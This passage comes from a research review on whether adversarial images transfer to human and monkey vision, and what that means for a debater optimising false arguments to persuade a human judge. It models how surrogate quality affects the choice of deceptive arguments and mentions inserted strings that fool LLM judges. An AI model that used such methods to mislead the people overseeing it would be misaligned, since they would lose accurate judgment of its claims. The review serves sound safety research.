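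Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second robust network, which had the same design and training but a different random starting point. People typically needed about twice as much perturbation as this network for the same disruption. Human vision may be that much sturdier, or the robust network may be a flawed model of it, in which case a better model would yield smaller perturbations that work. The researchers lean toward the second explanation and call their figures lower bounds, but the experiment can't show which is correct.

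The supplement also reports the effect of viewing time, which the researchers varied from 17 to 800 milliseconds, this time with a perturbation budget of 20. The disruption hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The eye normally rests on one spot for roughly 200 milliseconds, so 800 is enough for about four looks, and the effect is not limited to a single glance. But 800 milliseconds is too short to deliberate over a picture, and although people could take as long as they liked to answer, they could no longer see the picture to check it.

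### Was the observer fooled?

If a person looks at an altered photograph of a dog and says "bird", either the person has made a mistake or the picture now shows a bird. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues in effect treated the answers of people with no time limit as correct. Those people generally still gave the original label, so the people who saw the pictures only briefly had made a mistake.

This answer works for faint perturbations but not for the ones made on robust networks. The disruption from these perturbations does not fade by 800 milliseconds, and Gaziv and colleagues did not ask anyone to study the pictures at length. If people who did study them still said "bird", the 2018 test would count "bird" as the correct answer, and nobody would have been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, writing that fooling people with no time limit will require a better source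 of truth than people's own labels.

The small budget doesn't settle the matter either. Unrelated photographs are about 130 apart, but a perturbation of length 30 might still turn a dog into a bird, just as a few strokes of a pen turn a 3 into an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates this on 100 handwritten digits, using attacks that made small changes without altering a network's answer. When the attack limited how many pixels could change, at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label for 48 of the digits. Training had made a robust network insensitive to changes that people rightly noticed, so on successful attacks of this kind its labels matched people's 38 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for an undefended network.

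Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often attacks on a robust network change what people see. They attacked 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures in ten classes, with changes capped at 8 steps out of 255. The attack fooled their best network on 2,629 pictures, which three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. In 39 per cent of the 727 invalid pictures, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the picture clearly seemed to show the wrong thing. The remaining invalid pictures showed nothing clear.

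The paper is inconsistent about whether people misjudged these pictures. One caption presents some of them as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", which implies that people made a mistake. The main argument, that robustness tests should exclude the invalid pictures because the old labels no longer fit, implies that people were right. With only three human raters, all from the team, the exact share of invalid pictures is uncertain, but the problem does not depend on it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) likewise disputes the common assumption that a cap of 8 never changes the class that people see.

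The people in these experiments had to pick the category that best described the picture, so the right answer didn't depend on what had been photographed. It would if the viewer wanted to know what was in front of the camera, as with a doctored news photograph. In that case, "bird" would be wrong for a photograph of a dog, however birdlike the picture had become.

The effects are therefore weakest where people are most clearly wrong. At a cap of 2, a picture of an omelette still plainly shows an omelette, and the perturbation barely changes people's choices. At an L2 budget of 30, the effect is large, but at least some of the people who say "bird" are probably describing the picture accurately. An argument for a false claim avoids this particular problem, because the argument doesn't affect whether, for example, a passport will arrive in time.

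### Steering neurons

Recordings from monkeys show that very small changes to a picture can greatly change the brain's response. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, implanted electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects.

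Each of their six experiments took two days. On the first day, the team recorded the responses of about ten sites to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust network to predict those responses, and used its gradient to perturb new photographs so that chosen sites would become more active while the others stayed the same. On the second day, the monkeys saw the original and perturbed versions in random order, about 40 times each.

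The perturbations moved neural activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole range of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. The intended change was about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. One site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The effects were weaker and less precise than the network predicted. The network also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture, so an attacker would have to compute a new one each time.

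The perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, but they didn't test what the monkeys perceived. The researchers suggest that many different patterns of activity in this area may correspond to much the same perception. The experiment shows that perturbations can strongly control neurons without changing what the picture shows, but it provides no evidence that any judgment changed.

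In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, using recordings from face-responsive areas of two macaques' brains. Both networks predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, intended to raise or lower a site's activity gradually. In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second it was 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's changes tended to follow the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's changes affected textures such as hair and fur, as the account of adversarial training would suggest.

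The result rests on five recording sites in each animal, but it means that an attacker cannot tell from a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs whether it will make a good surrogate. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that predicting neurons well does not ensure control over them.

The evidence for humans is less direct. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used existing functional MRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, from four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. The researchers fitted networks to predict the responses of three brain areas, which specialise in faces, bodies and scenes, and then attacked the fitted models.

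Perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, could drastically change an ordinary model's predicted response. The same perturbation usually did little to another ordinary model, even though both had predicted the original scans well. Perturbations from robust models transferred better, mostly to other robust models. Robust models needed much larger perturbations for the same predicted effect, and at that size people could see what had changed. The attack made pictures look more like faces to raise the predicted response of the face area, and turned people into background to raise that of the scene area.

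No one returned to the scanner to view the perturbed pictures. The study therefore shows only that robust models make similar predictions about which changes matter to the brain, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say that new experiments must test those predictions.

### Where robust networks and people part ways

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training photographs, so further away the network need not agree with people. Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreements there by searching an image generator's inputs for pictures that one robust network confidently labelled, for example, a lion and another confidently labelled a container ship. They made 1,008 such pictures using four networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the pictures, with no time limit.

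The pictures were strange, but people mostly agreed about them. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time. On pictures built to make two networks disagree, each network predicted people's choices only 49 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A network that matched people could have scored higher on this test. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network predicted 86 to 88 per cent of the choices.

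Seventeen other robust networks, which had played no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. The more robust networks among the 17 did not appear to agree more with people, so making a network harder to fool does not by itself make it a better stand-in for a human observer.

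## Why the same perturbation affects a network and a person

It is not obvious why a perturbation computed on a network should affect a person. Researchers have offered two main explanations for why such perturbations work on networks. The first is that the perturbation adds a pattern that really is associated with the target category, such as cats, so any system that learned to recognise cats from photographs will respond to it. The second is that training leaves each network with accidental blind spots unrelated to cats, and the attack finds one of them. Such a blind spot should not recur in a different network, let alone in a brain.

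Transfer between networks is already evidence that accidental flaws don't fully explain adversarial examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a second network often gives an adversarial example the same wrong label as the first. That would be a strange coincidence if each network's errors came only from its own quirks.

### Brittle patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for shared features. They use "feature" for any number that a system can compute from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two categories, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and scale the feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst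 that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The term $\inf_\delta$ is the lowest value that any permitted perturbation $\delta$ can force. Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.5, which makes it a useful clue. If a small perturbation can shift it by 0.8, the average can fall to $-0.3$, and the clue then points to the wrong category. An ordinary network learns brittle clues like this one as readily as it learns ears and tails.

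To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the picture with that category. A picture that people would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat", with nothing cat-like about it except the perturbation. A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures and 10 per cent for guessing.

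In a harsher version, every category had one fixed replacement label, so that all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call real dogs cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained got 43.7 per cent right. It must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also helped it classify unperturbed photographs, which it could not have done if the perturbations only exploited a blind spot.

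They also trained five other network designs on the harsher set. The better a design then did on real photographs, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that design. This is what one would expect if both results depend on learning the same brittle features.

### Flaws that belong to one network

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that fool one network without transferring to others, and found that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about what guessing would give.

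They call such examples adversarial bugs. To measure how common bugs are, they attacked one network and gave the altered pictures to four others that differed from it only in their random starting point. If those four networks' answers barely moved, the attack had exploited something specific to the first network. With changes capped at 1 step out of 255, between 23 and 64 per cent of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, depending on the definition of "barely". With a cap of 8, no more than 0.2 per cent were. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures designed not to transfer, about 86 per cent went back to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95 per cent of the time.

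The experiments on people were unlikely to exploit bugs. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) mostly showed people pictures that had fooled all ten of their networks, and Veerabadran and colleagues rotated, shrank and shifted the pictures throughout the attack. Both procedures discard whatever is peculiar to one network, so the experiments could not have shown whether human vision has accidental flaws of its own.

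### From networks to people

The training experiments explain transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues describe the brittle features as incomprehensible to humans, so transfer to people requires the further claim that human vision uses some of them too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, raises the question of whether people would use these features to sort things if they could recognise them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests how people might already use them. Some brittle features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones. Others respond to artefacts of a particular photograph collection, and people would have no reason to share those features.

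Veerabadran and colleagues compared two very different network designs to find what people and networks have in common. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, loosely imitating the early stages of animal vision. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other, a method first developed for text. They trained one of each on the same data, and the two labelled ImageNet photographs with similar accuracy (86.3 and 86.6 per cent).

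They then repeated Experiment 4, in which people choose between two versions of a photograph perturbed toward different categories. People followed the convolutional network's perturbations on 51.5 per cent of trials and the self-attention network's on 52.5 per cent. Both rates were reliably above chance, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

Experiment 5 compared the two networks directly by showing 396 participants two versions of one photograph, each perturbed toward the same category by a different network with a cap of 16, and asking which looked more like that category. Participants preferred the self-attention version, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 13 percentage points for the preference. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original picture, and people's preference for a picture rose slightly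 with its advantage in edges (a rank correlation of 0.16). The self-attention network also scored higher on a test of reliance on shape, at 46.9 per cent against 41.7.

This is weaker evidence than Experiment 4 because both versions aimed at the same category and the question never changed. Someone who always picked the picture with clearer lines would have produced the same result without seeing anything cat-like in it. Veerabadran and colleagues did rule out differences in brightness and contrast.

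They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to "higher-order statistics of natural images". Average brightness is a simple statistic, while higher-order ones involve many pixels at once, such as the way short edges line up into a contour. If perturbations made with a network quite unlike the visual cortex affect people at least as much as those made with a network modelled on it, similar wiring can't be the main reason for transfer. The remaining explanation is the photographs the networks were trained on. But this is an argument by elimination, since the experiment varied the network's design and kept the training data the same.

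People could use the same features but give them much less weight. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that human vision learns from far richer material than a collection of photographs and serves many purposes besides naming objects. They cite studies in which training networks on more pictures, or on several tasks at once, made them harder to fool.

The results with robust networks also fit the idea that networks and people share features. Crawford and colleagues found that an attacker had to change pixel values by about 13 steps out of 255 on average to disturb the features a robust network uses, compared with about 3 for an ordinary network. If people also use the features that are harder to disturb, that would explain why Gaziv and colleagues could steer people only with perturbations from robust networks. If perturbations worked on people by hitting accidental flaws, there would be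 no reason for those from robust networks to work better.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the labels a network gives to such images. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people online. In seven of them, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a round golden blob it labelled a bagel. When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of people did better than chance. In a harder version with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88 per cent of people agreed with the machine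 more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that last way of counting. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who guesses will match the network about once. Anyone who matched it twice therefore counted as agreeing, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, they calculated, about 45 per cent of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. They worked out instead how often the average person matched the network:

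| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: network's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
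| 3D objects with altered textures: network's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

Every overall result is above chance, but most are far from general agreement. With 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures, and a few pictures that plainly showed their target, such as a chain-link fence, accounted for much of the agreement above chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, they took ten of the fooling images and changed only the wrong options. The network had labelled one picture, a glowing orange curve, "volcano", and the new wrong options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange glow. People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the wrong options were random, but 28.5 per cent when they were these competing labels, where chance was 25. The competing labels were chosen to resemble the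 pictures, so people might do badly on this test even with a rough human sketch of a volcano. But the network was more than 99 per cent confident in one label out of a thousand, while people apparently got only a general hint of something orange and bright.

The other experiments varied the pictures. When the researchers replaced fooling images with others that the network labelled the same way, people's agreement with the network ranged from below chance to well above it, depending on the picture. They made new static-like images by following a network's gradient, and people matched these to labels no better than chance. They also used 20 images that ten networks labelled confidently. Pairs of networks agreed on the label more than 90 per cent of the time, but with competing options a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time. People agreed with one another more than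 they agreed with the networks.

This last result limits what an ensemble attack can do. An image that fools many networks at once doesn't depend on the flaws of any single one, but it can still depend on patterns that all the networks use and people don't. Most of these networks learned from the same photographs and have similar designs, so they may also share artefacts.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of the objection. They doubted people could decipher perturbations spread thinly over every pixel, but thought the reason might be the eye's limited resolution rather than a different understanding of objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that changing an object's colour or pose also fools networks, and people see those changes clearly.

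The evidence still supports a modest overlap between human and network perception. People pick up some of the colours, curves and textures behind a network's mistake. This often lets them reject an unrelated label, but seldom lets them identify the one the network chose. The criticism of the answer options doesn't apply to Experiment 4 of Veerabadran and colleagues, because both options were versions of the same photograph and nobody could rule one out by its general colour or shape. Dujmović and colleagues also accept that brittle features play some role in human vision, and they cite the 2018 experiment with short glances as evidence of a small one.

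### What each explanation would mean for text

Ilyas and colleagues' definitions of useful and robust features carry over to arguments fairly easily. Let $x$ be an argument, $y$ whether its conclusion is true, and $f$ a cue such as technical detail, a confident tone or the number of references. In ordinary writing such cues probably correlate with truth to some extent, since someone who knows a subject can supply detail more easily. A reader who uses them will judge arguments better than one who doesn't. But a writer can easily add them to a false claim, so they are useful but not robust.

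If attackers mainly exploit shared features, an optimised argument should look like familiar persuasion taken further than usual. It should work on many readers because they have learned the same cues, so adding more judges would not help much. Judges could train themselves to ignore the cues, but they would lose some information. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, the robust network labelled 87.8 per cent of clean pictures correctly, compared with 94.1 per cent for the ordinary one.

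If attackers exploit accidental flaws in a person's judgment, the text might be strange and have no visible connection to the belief it produces. A paraphrase might make it fail, much as cropping a picture undoes an adversarial bug. The text should work on one person and fail on the next, so a majority vote would be a good defence. The attacker would also need to inspect the target's mind or test a great many texts on that person, since practising on anyone else would be useless.

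Since some images fooled ten networks but few people, an attacker who optimises text against several AI models standing in for a human judge might convince all of the models but no person. This matters for debate, where a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts would decide most cases.

Weaknesses that differ between people may also be easier to find than the accidental-flaws explanation implies. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures on the border between two of a network's categories, and people disagreed about how to classify them. It then fit networks to these individual differences using limited data on people's choices. An attacker might do the same with records of what one person has read and clicked on. The targeting that Sohl-Dickstein feared would also draw on a person's online history.

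### Does transfer rule out hidden control?

Some people who discuss AI risk online imagine a sequence of images that takes over a viewer's behaviour, which would be much more powerful than a misleading argument. The eyes send the brain roughly 8 million bits a second, by one estimate, and these people suppose the brain is so complicated that, for almost any state, some input must produce it.

Sceptics have used transfer to argue that adversarial examples would not give an attacker arbitrary control over people. If the same examples work on systems with very different designs, they reason, the examples can't exist merely because each system is complex enough to have some exploitable weakness. They must exploit something common to everything that has become good at interpreting pictures. Exploiting that common factor would only make one thing look like another, as an advertisement or a painting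 does. In one forum exchange, a participant who thought arbitrary control possible remarked that adversarial examples which work on AI systems trained on different data seem to look more reasonable to people. A sceptic replied that this finding is strong evidence against manipulative adversarial examples for humans.

The evidence supports this account for the examples that transfer. It matches what Crawford and colleagues found about bugs. In the discussion under the forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, one participant gives a similar rule of thumb, that attacks changing a single pixel usually fool one model, while pictures that confuse people tend to confuse many models.

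It is a much weaker argument that hidden control is impossible. Crawford and colleagues found bugs and shared features in the same network, so finding one kind of weakness in a system doesn't show that the other is absent. Most searches for perturbations that affect people have worked by attacking networks, and that method can only find weaknesses that people and networks share. Looking for flaws peculiar to one brain would require recordings from that brain. The monkey experiment comes closest, but it leaves open whether strong control over neurons would extend to behaviour.

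Even if the sceptics are right about hidden control, a judge in a debate would still be vulnerable. An attacker doesn't need to take over a judge's mind to get one false claim accepted, and if many people share the judge's weaknesses, the attacker can look for them by practising on others.

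## What would count as an adversarial argument

An adversarial argument is a text selected or optimised to make a reader accept a false claim. Some parts of the method for making an adversarial image have an obvious counterpart in text, and others have none.

| Part of the attack | With an image | With an argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | About 150,000 pixel values, each of which can move by a tiny amount | Words, which the attacker can only swap, add or delete whole |
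| Budget | A cap on the change to each pixel, or on the overall length of the change | No agreed measure; candidates include the number of changed words and readers' ratings of whether the meaning survived |
| Gradient | The exact direction in which to nudge every pixel | None for a human reader; the attacker compares many versions instead |
| Surrogate | One or more image classifiers | A model that predicts which arguments a reader will accept |
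| True label | The category that people give the original photograph, which a large change can alter | Whether the claim is true, which rewording normally cannot alter |

A pixel value can change from 120 to 122, but words have no in-between values. In the vacation debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Bob says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. He would have to replace at least one whole word to alter that sentence.

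The gradient of a language model can suggest which word to replace, but the attacker still has to make the swap and test the result, so attacks on text rely heavily on trial and error. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who swapped words by hand flipped a classifier's answer about half the time and needed only 10.9 tries on average, while some algorithms need thousands.

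Trial and error works on a classifier because an attacker can query it any number of times for almost nothing. Human readers have to be paid and get tired, so the attacker needs a surrogate to test arguments on.

A reader can also question an argument, which a viewer can't do with a perturbed image of an omelette. A judge can ask Bob which passport office offers the two-week service, and in a debate Alice has every reason to ask first. Bob's argument therefore has to hold up against questions Bob hasn't seen yet. Questioning doesn't always help the judge, because Bob can adjust to the questions. It helps only if a good question is easier to ask than to deflect, which is close to the central claim in Irving and colleagues' case for debate.

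### What the attacker no longer needs

An attacker can preserve the true label more easily with arguments than with images. The budget that limits changes to an image exists largely to protect the label, because a heavily perturbed dog may really look like a bird. Rewriting an argument doesn't change whether its claim is true, so Bob can rewrite the whole case for Bali and the claim stays false.

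*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) classifies attackers by the inputs they can submit. The most restricted attacker is given a photograph and can make only undetectable changes. A freer attacker can change anything as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate might crop a video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, since viewers will tolerate odd framing. Other attackers can submit any input that doesn't look suspicious, or any input that carries a required message.

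Most perturbation studies are near the restricted end of this range, while Bob is near the unrestricted end. He writes his own text instead of altering someone else's photograph, and he only has to argue for Bali, stay within the length limit, and avoid making the judge suspicious.

Whether rewording a text can change the right answer depends on the question. Rewording a film review can change whether it is positive, but rewording a witness's testimony can't change whether the witness saw the accident. Most research on adversarial text has dealt with questions about the text itself, while arguments for false claims usually concern facts about the world.

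### When two texts say the same thing

Attackers don't need to limit how much they change a text, but experimenters do. If readers accept a claim after one text and reject it after another, the second text may have contained better evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people two versions of the same image of an omelette. The verbal equivalent would be two texts that say the same thing, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether they do.

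Counting changed words is the simplest way to measure an edit, but it works badly because a single "not" can reverse a sentence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews of films and services that nine word-swapping attacks had altered to fool a classifier. The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether readers still gave a review its original positive or negative label.

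Readers gave the original label to 71.9 per cent of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8 per cent of untouched ones. That is a bigger drop than perturbations from ordinary networks caused in the cat-and-dog tasks, but the readers who gave a different label were probably right, because the alterations had probably changed what the reviews meant. Readers kept the original label least often, 55.4 per cent of the time, after the two attacks that they also rated worst at preserving meaning. They also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3 per cent of the attacked texts, against 21.4 per cent of the untouched ones, so these attacks were not very subtle.

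Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical wherever people read the text. This is fair for attacks that weren't designed to persuade readers, but it doesn't show that attacks designed for readers would fail.

Other researchers measure meaning directly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that human judges rate from 1 to 5 whether a change preserved the meaning, and that an attack should count only if the average rating passes a threshold. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a looser test in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, where people and a language model rewrote personal stories to make a lie detector misjudge them. Raters read a short summary of each original story and judged whether the rewritten version followed realistically from it. On this basis,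 the researchers discarded 70 of 293 human rewrites and none of the language model's 278.

The looser test allows any invented detail that fits the summary. A story about a family who got a new dog would still pass if the dog were given a name, a breed and a bad habit. In an argument, details like these may be what persuades the reader.

### The geometric argument

The claim that learned systems have errors close to almost every input relies heavily on geometry. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a geometric argument that covers any classifier that handles noise imperfectly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this argument on image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

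Take a photograph that a network labels correctly, and add random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that the network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall through the space of all possible pictures. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters. That part is a single number, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ however many pixels the picture has. A noisy copy becomes an error when this number exceeds the distance $d$ to the wall. This happens with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

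$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1 per cent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, so the nearest error lies $2.33\sigma$ away. The noise is typically much longer, about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528 and the typical length is about $388\sigma$. A network can therefore withstand 99 per cent of random changes of length $388\sigma$ and still have an error about 167 times closer. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 dimensions and usually puts very little of it in the direction of the nearest error, whereas an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

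Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks and compared the distances with the formula. Most were close. A network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. It also found an error with a different label at 0.024, so the formula is only approximate. A theorem about the bell curve shows that, whatever the boundary's shape, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can't exceed $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, and a flat boundary reaches this maximum. The theorem doesn't apply to the distance from the original photograph.

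The formula fits people much less well, even for photographs. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, random noise of length 30 raised people's error rate from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent. If the noise had pushed the extra 1.8 per cent of pictures across a flat boundary, the nearest errors would lie about 0.16 away. But the most effective perturbations had to reach a length of about 9, over fifty times as far, before people chose the attacker's category more than one time in ten. Steering someone to a particular wrong answer is harder than causing a mistake of any kind, but with the panda the difference was only about eightfold.

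Perhaps no surrogate is good enough yet to find the nearby errors. But it seems at least as likely that many human mistakes are lapses that happen on one viewing and not the next. The formula assumes that the same picture always gets the same answer, but a lapse has no fixed location for an attacker to target.

The formula can't be applied to arguments because there is no way to add a little Gaussian noise to a paragraph. Replacing words at random produces nonsense, and a judge who rejects nonsense has made no error.

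A version of the argument covers inputs made of separate parts. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that if an input has $n$ independent parts and a classifier errs on some fixed share of inputs, an attacker can make it err on nearly any input by changing roughly $\sqrt{n}$ parts. For a text of 400 words, that would suggest about 20 words, up to a constant factor. But the theorem assumes independence, and the words of an argument depend heavily on one another. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave to future work whether even photographs meet the theorem's conditions, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) cautions that attacks of this kind don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

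Requiring an argument to make sense may remove many of the errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task and found adversarial errors almost everywhere. When they confined the attacker to inputs of the kind that the task naturally produces, 90 per cent of these errors disappeared. The rest mostly lay near the true boundary between categories and resembled ordinary hard cases. An attacker who has to write readable arguments is similarly restricted, so the errors they can cause may cluster around questions that are already difficult. This would reassure a judge only a little, since people would mainly use debate for difficult questions.

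When Bob is free to rewrite everything, nearness matters less than how often a misleading argument occurs among the ones Bob can write and whether Bob can recognise one before the judge reads it.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

A simple model shows how much the surrogate matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that Bob writes $N$ arguments for a false claim. Their power to persuade people varies along a bell curve, and so do the scores that a surrogate gives them. Bob submits the argument with the highest score. Its expected persuasiveness, in standard deviations above the average argument, is

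$$\rho \, m_N,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the surrogate's scores and real persuasiveness, and $m_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 draws, $m_N$ is about 3.24.

| Arguments written | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

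The correlation of 0.2 has some basis in the image experiments, since it is the average of the three rank correlations that Veerabadran and colleagues found between a network's preferences and people's. With a surrogate that weak, the argument it ranks highest out of 1,000 lies only about 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for a perfect surrogate. Bob would do about as well by writing two or three arguments and knowing for certain which was best. Writing a million arguments instead of a thousand adds another 0.3 standard deviations, while raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 adds almost 1. So Bob should improve the surrogate before he expands the search.

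Attackers need human data to build better surrogates, and this limits them. Suppose an average argument for the false claim persuades 20 per cent of readers, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across arguments. The argument Bob chooses with the weak surrogate would persuade about 23 per cent of readers, and the one he chooses with a perfect surrogate would persuade about 36 per cent.

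Bob could do without a surrogate by showing every argument to people and counting how many it persuades. With three readers for each argument, the measured rates would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.21, so 3,000 readings would give Bob no more than the weak surrogate did. With 64 readers each, the correlation rises to about 0.71 and the winning argument would persuade roughly 31 per cent, but this takes 64,000 readings for one claim. An attacker can spread that effort over many claims by training a model on the readers' choices and reusing it.

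The model favours Bob by assuming that the surrogate is as informative about the arguments it scores highest as about ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues link adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A hard enough search may find texts that exploit a quirk of the surrogate. Automated judges, language models that grade text in place of people, have many such quirks. In an example from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a minimal change to the text raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10. Some attacks on automated judges insert strings that would give a person no reason to change a verdict, so Bob might find text that scores well with such a judge but persuades nobody.

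The model could also underestimate Bob. If a few arguments were far more persuasive than a bell curve predicts, finding one would gain him much more than 3.2 standard deviations, provided his surrogate could recognise it.

### Misheard words

The frequency of misleading inputs is easier to measure in speech than in argument, because a listener either hears the spoken word or doesn't. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a mouth form one sound changes which sound a person hears. They kept the audio of each word unchanged and paired it with video of the speaker mouthing something slightly different.

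Of 200 common words, 147 contained sounds that seemed open to this trick. Twenty listeners got 24.8 per cent of those words wrong with the misleading video and 10 per cent wrong with sound alone. Misleading video also raised errors from 13.4 to 32.8 per cent on a set of short sentences from *Little Women* that the researchers expected to be open to the trick.

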